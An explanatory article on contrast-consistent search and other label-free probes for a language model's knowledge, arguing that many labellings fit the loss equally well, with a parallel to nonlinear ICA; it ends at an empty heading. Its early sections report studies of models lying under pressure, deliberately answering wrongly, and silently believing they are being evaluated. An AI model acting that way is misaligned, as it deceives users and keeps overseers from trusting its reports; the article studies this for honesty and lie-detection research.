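# Identifying a language model's own knowledge without labels, and the parallel with disentangled representations

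## How a probe can look for knowledge without labels

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, and most then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model learns a great deal of information about the world in training, but its answers don't always reflect that information. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have tried to identify a model's knowledge from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, instead of relying on its answers. Some of their methods are unsupervised, meaning they use no labels marking which answers are correct.

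Several different patterns inside the model can fit these methods' search criterion equally well, and at most one of them is the model's own knowledge. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. A similar problem had already come up in research on images, where researchers wanted a network to separate the factors behind a picture, such as an object's position and colour, using only unlabelled pictures. A theorem showed that unlabelled pictures alone are not enough to identify these factors, and later work found extra assumptions that make it possible.

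In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use "knowledge" as shorthand for the real-world information encoded in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They leave aside whether a model believes anything in the human sense. They focus on the fact that something in the weights makes the model's predictions consistently correct, and that people would like access to it.

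### Why asking the model is not enough

Simply asking a model what it knows may not work, because no common training method rewards truth as such. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people engaged may produce compelling falsehoods. A model trained on human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. Making the model bigger does not obviously help, because the problem is what training rewards rather than what the model can work out.

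*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later measured the gap between what models say and what they appear to know. It asked each model about a fact several times in a neutral way and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. It then put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else, such as drafting a press statement, and counted a lie whenever the statement contradicted the belief. Of the 30 early-2025 models tested, none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The finding more likely to still hold is that models trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs but did not state them more faithfully.

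Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a clearer example in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They collected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the user sounded neutral but incorrectly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. The model had the right answer available in both conditions.

A model's activations sometimes contain information that its text leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to turn activations into readable descriptions and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases which they interpreted as the model believing it was being evaluated without saying so.

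### Why labels are hard to get

The standard tool for reading a model's activations directly is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from those activations. Training a probe with labels is routine. A researcher collects statements, labels each as true or false, records the model's activations on each one, and fits the probe to predict the labels.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions (who married whom, which company made a product, which label released a record, who wrote a book), sampling 1,000 answers to each. It compared how well the model's own probabilities and a linear probe, trained with labels on the model's activations, ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The probe did better in all three models, by a relative margin that averaged 40%, ranging from 14%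 for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

But the labels in that experiment record facts about the world, such as who wrote a book. To find out what the model knows, a researcher needs labels for the model's knowledge. What people know, what they think the model knows, and what the model knows can all differ. Suppose the model is wrong about who wrote an obscure novel, and the researcher has looked up the right answer. The researcher's labels then train the probe to classify a statement as true even though the model, if it represents the matter at all, represents it as false. With enough such labels, the probe moves towards predicting human opinion. And if the model one day knows things that no person does, researchers will not be able to look up the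 answers to label them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that nobody currently has a well-defined procedure for producing labels of what a model knows.

Catching the model in a contradiction does not supply those labels either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that any confident label of "honest" or "deceptive" depends on a claim about the model's internal beliefs, and that such claims are hard to establish and may in the worst case have no determinate answer. One difficulty they raise is that a prompt can change what the model believes. A model that says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another may be lying in the second, or may be sincerely reporting a view that the new context gave it. Wang and colleagues add that honesty matters most where people cannot check it, for instance when a model has private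 information about its own goals.

### Contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses a logical property of truth instead of labels. When a statement is clearly true or false, its negation has the opposite truth value. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

The raw material is the contrast pair: the same question written twice, once with each of two opposite answers attached. Farquhar and colleagues use this example:

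- Are cats mammals? Yes
- Are cats mammals? No

We call the first text $x^+$ and the second $x^-$. The researcher only needs to know that one of them is right, not which one. The two answers can be "Yes" and "No" or, for a film review, "positive" and "negative".

The researcher feeds each text to the model and records the activations at one chosen layer (a network processes its input in a series of layers). The researcher usually records them at the last word or word fragment, by which point the model has processed the whole text. This gives two lists of numbers, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, and leaves the model unchanged.

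These two lists differ for at least two reasons. One text is true and the other false, which is the difference of interest. But one text also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and that difference is easy to see and useless. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent and would answer "Yes" to everything. To remove this shortcut, CCS normalises the two halves of the dataset separately. It takes the average $\mu^+$ of all activations from the "Yes" texts and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same with the average $\mu^-$ of the "No" texts:

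$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Burns and colleagues also rescale the numbers, which they found less important, while Farquhar and colleagues divide each half by its standard deviation. Both halves then centre on zero, and the last word no longer splits the data into two clumps. Subtracting an average removes only the part of the "Yes" effect that is the same for every question, so Farquhar and colleagues describe the removal as partial.

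### Training the probe

The probe turns the normalised activations into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training means choosing $\theta$ and $b$. In ordinary supervised training the labels guide that choice. CCS uses two penalties in their place. The consistency term asks the two probabilities to add up to one:

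$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2$$

On its own this has a lazy solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it exactly. The confidence term therefore pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

The confidence term has a lazy solution of its own, an output of 0 for everything, which the consistency term rules out. The full loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the contrast pairs. A few values for a single pair show how they work together:

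| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues start from random weights and adjust them step by step to lower the loss. They do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, without using correct answers to adjust the weights or to choose the run.

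To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]$$

For the third row of the table, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, and anything above 0.5 counts as a "Yes". The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$. Because the sigmoid is increasing, that happens exactly when $\theta^{\top}\left(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\right)$ is positive. The constant $b$ cancels, so a trained CCS probe amounts to one direction in the space of activation differences, and its answer to a question depends only on the sign of the pair's difference along that direction.

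### The missing bit

The last two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns each probability $p$ into $1-p$, which leaves the loss unchanged for a probe whose probabilities add up to one. CCS can therefore at best sort the questions into two groups, without determining which group is "Yes".

Burns and colleagues chose between the two readings by scoring both against the correct answers of the test set and keeping the better one. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. It uses only one bit of label information, which a handful of questions with known answers would supply in practice. Keeping the better reading raises the scores slightly. No CCS result can fall below 50%, and random guessing would average about 52% on a test set of 400 questions. The model's direct answers, which serve as the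 comparison, are scored only once.

In an appendix to the same work, Burns and colleagues sketch a way to tell which group is true without labels. If statements A and B land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group containing "A and B" is therefore the false one. This works if the model handles such compound statements properly. Burns and colleagues offered the method as a possibility in principle and did not use it in their evaluation.

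### Two simpler methods

If the two texts in a pair differ almost only in whether they are true, the difference between their activations should mostly reflect truth. Standard tools for finding structure in data might then work as well as a special loss.

The first such tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues computed the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for every pair, took the top principal component of these differences, and split the questions at zero along it. A CCS classifier has the same form, but PCA picks the direction by variance alone, without using consistency. It therefore relies on truth being salient, meaning that truth shows more strongly in the activation differences than anything else does. Burns and colleagues point out that stretching a direction in the activations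 and shrinking the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so a large variance need not mean that a direction matters to the model.

The second tool, which Farquhar and colleagues added to the comparison, is k-means clustering with two clusters. The algorithm starts from two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Like CCS, PCA and k-means don't determine which side means "true", so Farquhar and colleagues use the same bit of label information to decide.

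### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten datasets that covered sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense, and questions about a passage. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with the two answers equally common, trained on 60% of them without labels and tested on the rest, using about nine different wordings per dataset. One model, T0, had seen nine of the ten datasets in its own training, so they left it out of the averages. The remaining five give these accuracies, in per cent:

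| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Asking directly, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| PCA on pair differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

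The main result is CCS's gain of 4 points over the calibrated direct answers, 71.2% against 67.2%. Calibration here means moving the model's cut-off so that it gives each of the two answers equally often. Without it, a model can lean so heavily towards one answer that its replies hide what it has worked out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model judged 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and answered "YES" every time. A probe trained with labels on the model's activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but the gap between the model's own output scores for "YES" and "NO" already did so 89% of the time. A single correction to the cut-off raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 50% to 81%, so most of what looked like hidden knowledge came from a badly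 placed cut-off. CCS gets a similar correction from its normalisation step, which removes any overall pull towards "Yes", so it is fairer to compare it with the calibrated answers than with the raw ones, over which it gains 8 points.

The average gain of 4 points is also uneven across models. T5 gained 12.7 points, RoBERTa lost 2.2, and without T5 the average gain is a little under 2. Sensitivity to wording improved more evenly, with accuracy varying about half as much between phrasings under CCS as under calibrated direct answers. PCA came within about a point of CCS on average, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. All the unsupervised methods stayed more than 12 points below the probe trained with labels.

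Besides accuracy, Burns and colleagues wanted a method that still works when the model's answers are wrong. To test this, they put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would go on to answer falsely. Most of the models were largely unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's calibrated direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model retained knowledge its false answers didn't reflect. However, Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may come from the unusual prompt and have little to do with imitating false answers.

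In a stronger test, Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and placed the candidate answer in the middle of the text, where the output at the end should carry little information about it. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy on product reviews, compared with 71.6% for the best result they could get from the outputs. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others with different answer words, so the direction is not specific to one task. They did not test models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

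The debate starts from these results, which show that activations contain a direction that often agrees with the correct answers and that a search without labels can often find it. Whether that direction is the model's knowledge is a separate question that depends on identifiability.

### What "identifiable" means

Someone thinks of two numbers and reveals only that they add up to 30. The numbers could be 10 and 20, or 5 and 25, so they are not identifiable from the sum. Hearing the sum again, or to more decimal places, does not help.

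Now suppose the person adds that the numbers multiply to 200. They must be 10 and 20, although we still don't know which one the person thought of first. The numbers are identifiable up to their order, which doesn't matter for most purposes. An assumption can also determine the answer, just as the extra fact did. A listener who assumes that the two numbers are equal will conclude that both are 15. Here the assumption is false, but the listener couldn't detect the mistake from the sum alone.

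A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, or up to stated harmless changes. For CCS, the data are the activations on contrast pairs, and the main assumption is that truth satisfies consistency and confidence while few other features do. CCS leaves open which sign of the direction means "true", but one bit of information settles that. It would be much more serious if many unrelated directions satisfied the criterion. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss by itself accepts any yes-or-no labelling of the questions, so anything that singles out knowledge has to come from something other than the loss.

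The accuracy figures don't show whether the probe has found what the model itself takes to be true. All ten datasets consist of questions people can already answer. On such questions, a feature that tracks what the model takes to be true will mostly agree with one that tracks what a well-informed person would say, so either could produce a score of 71.2%. A feature that behaves like truth on the tests applied is a truth-like feature, whether or not it is the model's own view. Representing other people's opinions would also help a model predict human writing. To tell such features apart, a researcher needs questions on which they disagree and independent evidence of which answer is the model's own.

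## Why the consistency loss accepts every yes-or-no labelling

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to meet the CCS criterion. Farquhar and colleagues examined the loss function on its own and proved two theorems about it, both concerning labellings. A labelling $h$ is any rule that assigns 1 ("Yes") or 0 ("No") to every question. The rule could follow the correct answers, a series of coin tosses, or whether the question has an even number of letters.

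### Any labelling can reach zero loss

Theorem 1 concerns the probe that gives the "Yes" text of each pair the value of the labelling and the "No" text the opposite value:

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

This probe has a loss of exactly zero, and it answers every question as $h$ does. The proof is a substitution into the CCS formulas:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0$$

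$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\right\}^2 = 0$$

The second line is zero because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is 0. Neither penalty can be negative, so no probe has a lower loss. The probe also gives the same answers as $h$, because $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ both equal $h(q_i)$, and so does their average. The proof does not depend on what the questions are about.

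Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible labellings, so $N$ questions have $2^N$. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions for most datasets, which gives roughly $4 \times 10^{180}$ labellings. One of them is entirely correct, and it has the same consistency loss as all the others. Collecting more contrast pairs of the same kind only increases the number of labellings that share this loss.

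The loss can even be higher for an accurate report of a model's beliefs than for an overconfident one. Suppose a model treats a statement as 60% likely. An accurate probe would output 0.6 and 0.4, which are perfectly consistent but have a confidence penalty of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0001, however confident the model actually is. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) concludes that CCS could at best recover what a model believes outright, not how strongly it believes it.

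Burns and colleagues made a claim about the features that language models are likely to have. Theorem 1 doesn't show how many such features there are, because a labelling can be mathematically possible without a model having a feature that matches it. Only experiments on models can test the claim.

### Flipping a probe's answers

A real probe never reaches zero loss, because the sigmoid function's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 2 shows that the loss formula does not favour the truthful probe even among these imperfect probes. For any probe $p$ and any labelling $g$, there is a new probe that answers every question as $g$ does and has the same loss as $p$. Wherever $p$'s answer differs from $g$, the new probe replaces both of $p$'s outputs for that question with one minus their value.

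Farquhar and colleagues write the flip with a continuous version of "exclusive or" (XOR), the operation that is true when exactly one of two things is true:

$$a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

When $b$ is 0 this leaves $a$ alone, and when $b$ is 1 it gives $1-a$. If $f_p(q_i)$ is the original probe's yes-or-no answer, the new probe is

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right]$$

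The square bracket equals 1 exactly where the probe and the labelling disagree.

Here is what happens to a pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2:

| | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Original confidence | Symmetrised confidence | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| After the flip | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The averaged prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15, so "Yes" becomes "No". The consistency term stays at 0.01, because the two outputs add up to 0.1 too much before the flip and 0.1 too little after it, and squaring removes the sign. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01. With the loss that Burns and colleagues used, the flipped probe would therefore have a lower loss, 0.02 instead of 0.05, and the theorem would be false.

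The mismatch arises because the original confidence term measures only how close an output is to 0. In the pair (0.9, 0.2) it registers the 0.2 and ignores the 0.9, which is closer to certainty. This creates a downward bias. A probe that had to output the same number $k$ for every text would have a loss of $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which is lowest at $k = 0.4$ instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want such a bias, so they counted closeness to 1 as well. Let $d(u) = \min\{u,\, 1-u\}$ be the distance from an output $u$ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The symmetrised term is then

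$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\left\{d\left(p(x_i^+)\right),\; d\left(p(x_i^-)\right)\right\}^2$$

With this symmetrised term, the proof is short. Flipping a pair turns each output $u$ into $1-u$, which is just as far from the nearer of 0 and 1, so the term doesn't change. The consistency term doesn't change either, but the averaged prediction goes from $\tilde p$ to $1 - \tilde p$, on the other side of 0.5. This holds for each question separately, so flipping any selection of questions leaves the total loss unchanged. The published proof doesn't address exact ties. If the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5, flipping doesn't change it and the answer stays "No". A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything therefore can't become any other classifier this way, but a trained probe will almost never produce an exact tie.

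The asymmetry in the original loss doesn't make it favour correct answers. Flipping a pair lowers that loss if the two outputs add up to more than one and raises it if they add up to less, but whether the sum is slightly above or below one has no evident connection with the answer being correct. Theorem 1 holds for both versions of the loss.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems show that the right functions from texts to probabilities exist, but CCS searches only among linear probes on a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues say they haven't proved that a linear probe can express every labelling.

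On the training questions, a linear probe can often fit almost any yes-or-no labelling with a loss close to zero. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120 activations per layer for each word or word fragment, while 600 contrast pairs contain only 1,200 texts. With more adjustable weights than texts, a researcher can usually find weights that give each text any chosen score. The normalisation step, however, requires the scores to have the same average over the "Yes" texts as over the "No" texts. That excludes two labellings, "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything. For any other labelling, suitable weights exist, and multiplying them by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as one likes.

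A probe that fits coin tosses in this way has only memorised them and would fail on new questions. The directions that Burns and colleagues found worked on new questions and even on other datasets, so they must follow something the model represents. The labellings we might realistically mistake for truth are therefore those that match some feature in the activations.

Even those must meet a further condition. Suppose half the questions mention Alice and half mention Bob, and the labelling assigns "Yes" to the Alice questions and "No" to the Bob questions. Under Theorem 1, the probe must then give a high probability to Alice texts that end in "Yes" and Bob texts that end in "No". A direction that only tracks whether a text mentions Alice fails, because it gives both texts of a pair the same probability, which is inconsistent. The probe needs the XOR of "mentions Alice" and "ends in No".

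A linear probe can't compute the XOR from separate directions for the two features. Let $\alpha$ be what Alice adds to the score, $\beta$ what the ending "No" adds, and $c$ the constant. The probe needs $\alpha + c$ and $\beta + c$ to be positive, so $\alpha + \beta + 2c$ must be positive. It also needs $c$ and $\alpha + \beta + c$ to be negative, so $\alpha + \beta + 2c$ must be negative. These requirements contradict each other, so the probe works only if the model already represents the XOR along its own direction.

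Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found evidence that a model does this even for unrelated features, a strange result that Marks had set out to refute. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes trained with labels on one layer of LLaMA-2-13B could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was true, a combination with no obvious use. Marks then subtracted the average of the negated statements and the average of the others separately, much as CCS does. After this, a linear probe could no longer detect negation but could still detect the XOR. The effect may be weaker elsewhere, since a commenter who tried something similar with another model and Amazon reviews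 got above 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR.

Excluding XORs from the search would not help CCS, because truth, the feature it is meant to find, is also an XOR. A text in a contrast pair is true when either the correct answer is Yes or the text ends in No, but not both.

### Which solution training reaches

When many solutions fit equally well, the outcome depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over the others. Farquhar and colleagues list the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as possible influences, but note that no robust argument connects any of these to knowledge. In their experiments, CCS often learned a distracting feature that they had inserted into the text.

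Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar failure without planting anything. They ran CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements about science and companies, each paired with its negation. At the three layers they report, the loss was close to perfect, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was between 50.2% and 56.8%, close to the minimum of 50%. At two of the layers, the probe had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence was negated. It gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, although only about half of each were true. At the third layer, it reached a low loss in some other way and was no more accurate.

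Normalisation was meant to prevent this, and for a linear probe it largely should, because it makes the average score the same for both kinds of sentence. But the probes that produced these numbers had a hidden layer of 100 units, which let them pick up differences other than the average. Levinstein and Herrmann say their other set-ups gave similar results. Their numbers are good evidence that a probe can have a very low loss and still give nearly useless answers, but weaker evidence about how often linear CCS fails in this way.

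### Adding more logic

An obvious objection is that CCS uses very little logic. Correct labels must also follow the rules for "and", "or" and "if… then", and labels assigned by coin toss would soon break them.

Adding the logical rules for "and" and "or" would exclude many labellings. Take the statements A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", each with its own contrast pair. CCS accepts all 16 labellings of the four, but only 4 of them satisfy the rules, one for each way of labelling A and B. The rules can also settle which side means "true", as Burns and colleagues suggested, but not which of the 4 remaining labellings is correct. In general, if a dataset contains $n$ logically independent statements and any number of compounds built from them, $2^n$ labellings satisfy the rules. "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" are logically independent, and so are most of the things people want to ask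 a model about.

Implications between ordinary statements could exclude more labellings. If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal, so one of the four ways of answering the two statements is excluded. This provides $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits of information, while negation excludes two of the four and provides one bit. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), a benchmark of how well models' answers follow such rules, gives the same two values. Logic alone doesn't establish that dogs are mammals, so a researcher who adds that rule is supplying a fact about animals, which is a label in another form. Enough facts of this kind could narrow the labellings considerably, but only on subjects that people already understand.

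Requiring transitivity excludes far more labellings, but the loss still can't identify the correct one. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to rankings, such as countries by size. Separate comparisons can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so they designed a loss for the whole list that gives each item its own rank. Eight items allow 28 comparisons, which can be answered in about 268 million ways, and only 40,320 of these are proper orderings. Yet the ideal loss is zero for every one of those orderings, including alphabetical order and the correct order reversed. The probes did better than prompting on two small models, but the variant with the best average result doesn't guarantee transitivity.

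In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. They add simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be right. Without the rules, accuracy fell only moderately on questions about common misconceptions, but on a task of choosing the better of two replies, the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit most of their success to the mutual predictions and see the rules mainly as a guard against such degenerate solutions.

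### Coherent beliefs that are not the model's own

If a probe had to obey every law of logic over every combination of statements, the labellings it could give would be the complete and consistent descriptions of how the world might be. One describes the actual world, and another describes a world in which Napoleon won at Waterloo, with everything else adjusted to fit. In that world, too, each statement or its negation holds but never both, and "A and B" holds exactly when A and B do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give "true at world w" as an example of a property that can't be distinguished from truth by coherence. They expect that many such properties would remain even after testing a wider range of compound sentences.

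Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't change this. Any weighted mixture of possible worlds obeys the axioms of probability, so any coherent person's degrees of belief pass the consistency check, however mistaken they are.

In their earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann argued the point with mixed properties such as "true and commonly believed". For any statement $x$, any property $P$ and any probability function,

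$$\Pr\left(x \wedge P(x)\right) + \Pr\left(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)\right) = 1$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The two probabilities add up to one, as CCS requires. There is a catch, though. The second term is the negation of the whole condition, which differs from the same condition applied to the statement "not $x$". Take a true but obscure fact. Few people believe it, and its negation is false, so neither text of the contrast pair is "true and commonly believed". A probe that followed the property literally would output 0 for both and incur the full consistency penalty. To pass, it would have to treat the two texts of a pair differently, as the probe in Theorem 1 does. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that the full set of probability axioms excludes some of these properties. Truth at another possible world needs no such adjustment, so their conclusion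 that coherence can't single out truth still holds.

They also reported that probes trained on labelled affirmative statements scored only 37% to 41% on negated scientific facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether that finding is general and suggests that it depends more on the language model than on the probe. The argument about coherence doesn't depend on this finding.

Stricter logical requirements could even make a search less likely to pick out a model's own views. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case in which LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not. That model is old, and its answers may not match its activations. But if a model's internal views are also a little inconsistent, a search for perfect consistency would rank a consistent fictional point of view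 above them.

Farquhar and colleagues expect richer constraints to rule out the crudest rival features, such as one that tracks a random word at the end of the prompt, but not features that represent what some other agent believes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses "coherence" to mean how probable a model finds a set of answers taken together, rather than logical consistency. Its main guarantee holds when the model's prior expectations already closely approximate the process that generated the data. Herrmann and Levinstein keep logical coherence as one of four requirements. The others are accuracy on questions with known answers, a representation that works the same way across subjects, and evidence that the model uses that representation to produce its output.

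## Why independent factors cannot be recovered from data alone

Researchers met the problem of too many equally good solutions long before CCS, when they tried to separate the factors behind an image. Suppose a program draws simple pictures from three settings (an object's shape, colour and position), then saves the pictures and discards the settings. The settings are latent factors, unobserved variables that we assume generate the data. Disentangled representation learning aims to train a network, on the pictures alone, to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, each following a different factor. Such a list is called a disentangled representation. If only the object's colour changes, only one number changes.

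A list of numbers can hold the same information without being disentangled. If one number is the sum of colour and position and another is their difference, a computer can still work out both factors, but each number changes whenever either one does. Researchers call such a representation entangled. They wanted disentangled ones because people can read them directly, and because they expected later tasks to need fewer training examples.

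The main clue for separating the factors is their independence. If the program picks each setting at random, knowing an object's colour doesn't help us predict its position. Researchers hoped that only the true factors, or trivial changes to them, would be independent in this way. This is true for one kind of mixture.

### Linear mixtures

Suppose two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices:

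$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2$$

We have the recordings $x_1$ and $x_2$ but know neither the voices $s_1$ and $s_2$ nor the four weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for a linear transformation of the recordings whose outputs are as independent of each other as possible.

Correlations alone don't provide enough information to determine the four unknown weights, because two recordings give only two variances and one covariance. After we remove the correlation and scale both signals to the same variance, a rotation is still unknown, because every rotated version of the two signals is equally uncorrelated.

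If the sources are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve, nothing else in the data can determine the rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why. For $n$ uncorrelated Gaussian signals with variance 1, the probability density is

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2\right)$$

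which depends only on the distance from the centre. A scatter plot of two such signals is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same however far we turn it.

Other distributions do reveal the rotation. Two independent sources that are uniform, with every value in a range equally likely, fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The two coordinates of the diamond are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be close to zero. ICA picks up this dependence from statistics beyond the covariances and turns the diamond back into a square. Principal component analysis can't, since it removes only correlations, a difference that Comon (1994) pointed out in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*

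Comon proved that independent, non-Gaussian sources are recoverable from a linear mixture except for their order and scale. Both exceptions are harmless, because the numbering of the speakers is arbitrary, and doubling a voice while halving its weights gives the same recordings. The underlying mathematics goes back to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s, and *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* later gave a simpler proof.

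### Nonlinear mixtures

Pictures are not linear mixtures of their factors. When a white square moves across a black background, the pixels at its edges switch between black and white, which no weighted sum of the square's position and size can reproduce. The natural next step was to keep assuming that the sources are independent but allow any smooth, reversible mixing.

The guarantee does not hold when the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function, the problem always has infinitely many solutions, which differ by more than order and scale. They published a fuller journal article in 1999.

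Their argument includes a way to construct, from any two variables, a function of both that is independent of one of them. For example, people's heights and weights are related, but for each person we can compute the share of people of the same height who weigh less. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and the percentile together determine weight, so they pass as the two independent components behind the data. Weight and a height percentile among people of equal weight would pass too. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as a component.

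Non-Gaussianity doesn't help here as it did in the linear case. A nonlinear function can stretch and squeeze a single variable into any continuous distribution, so we can no longer tell from a variable's distribution whether it is a genuine source. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that extra information, such as the order of measurements in time, can make nonlinear mixtures identifiable again.

### The theorem about disentanglement

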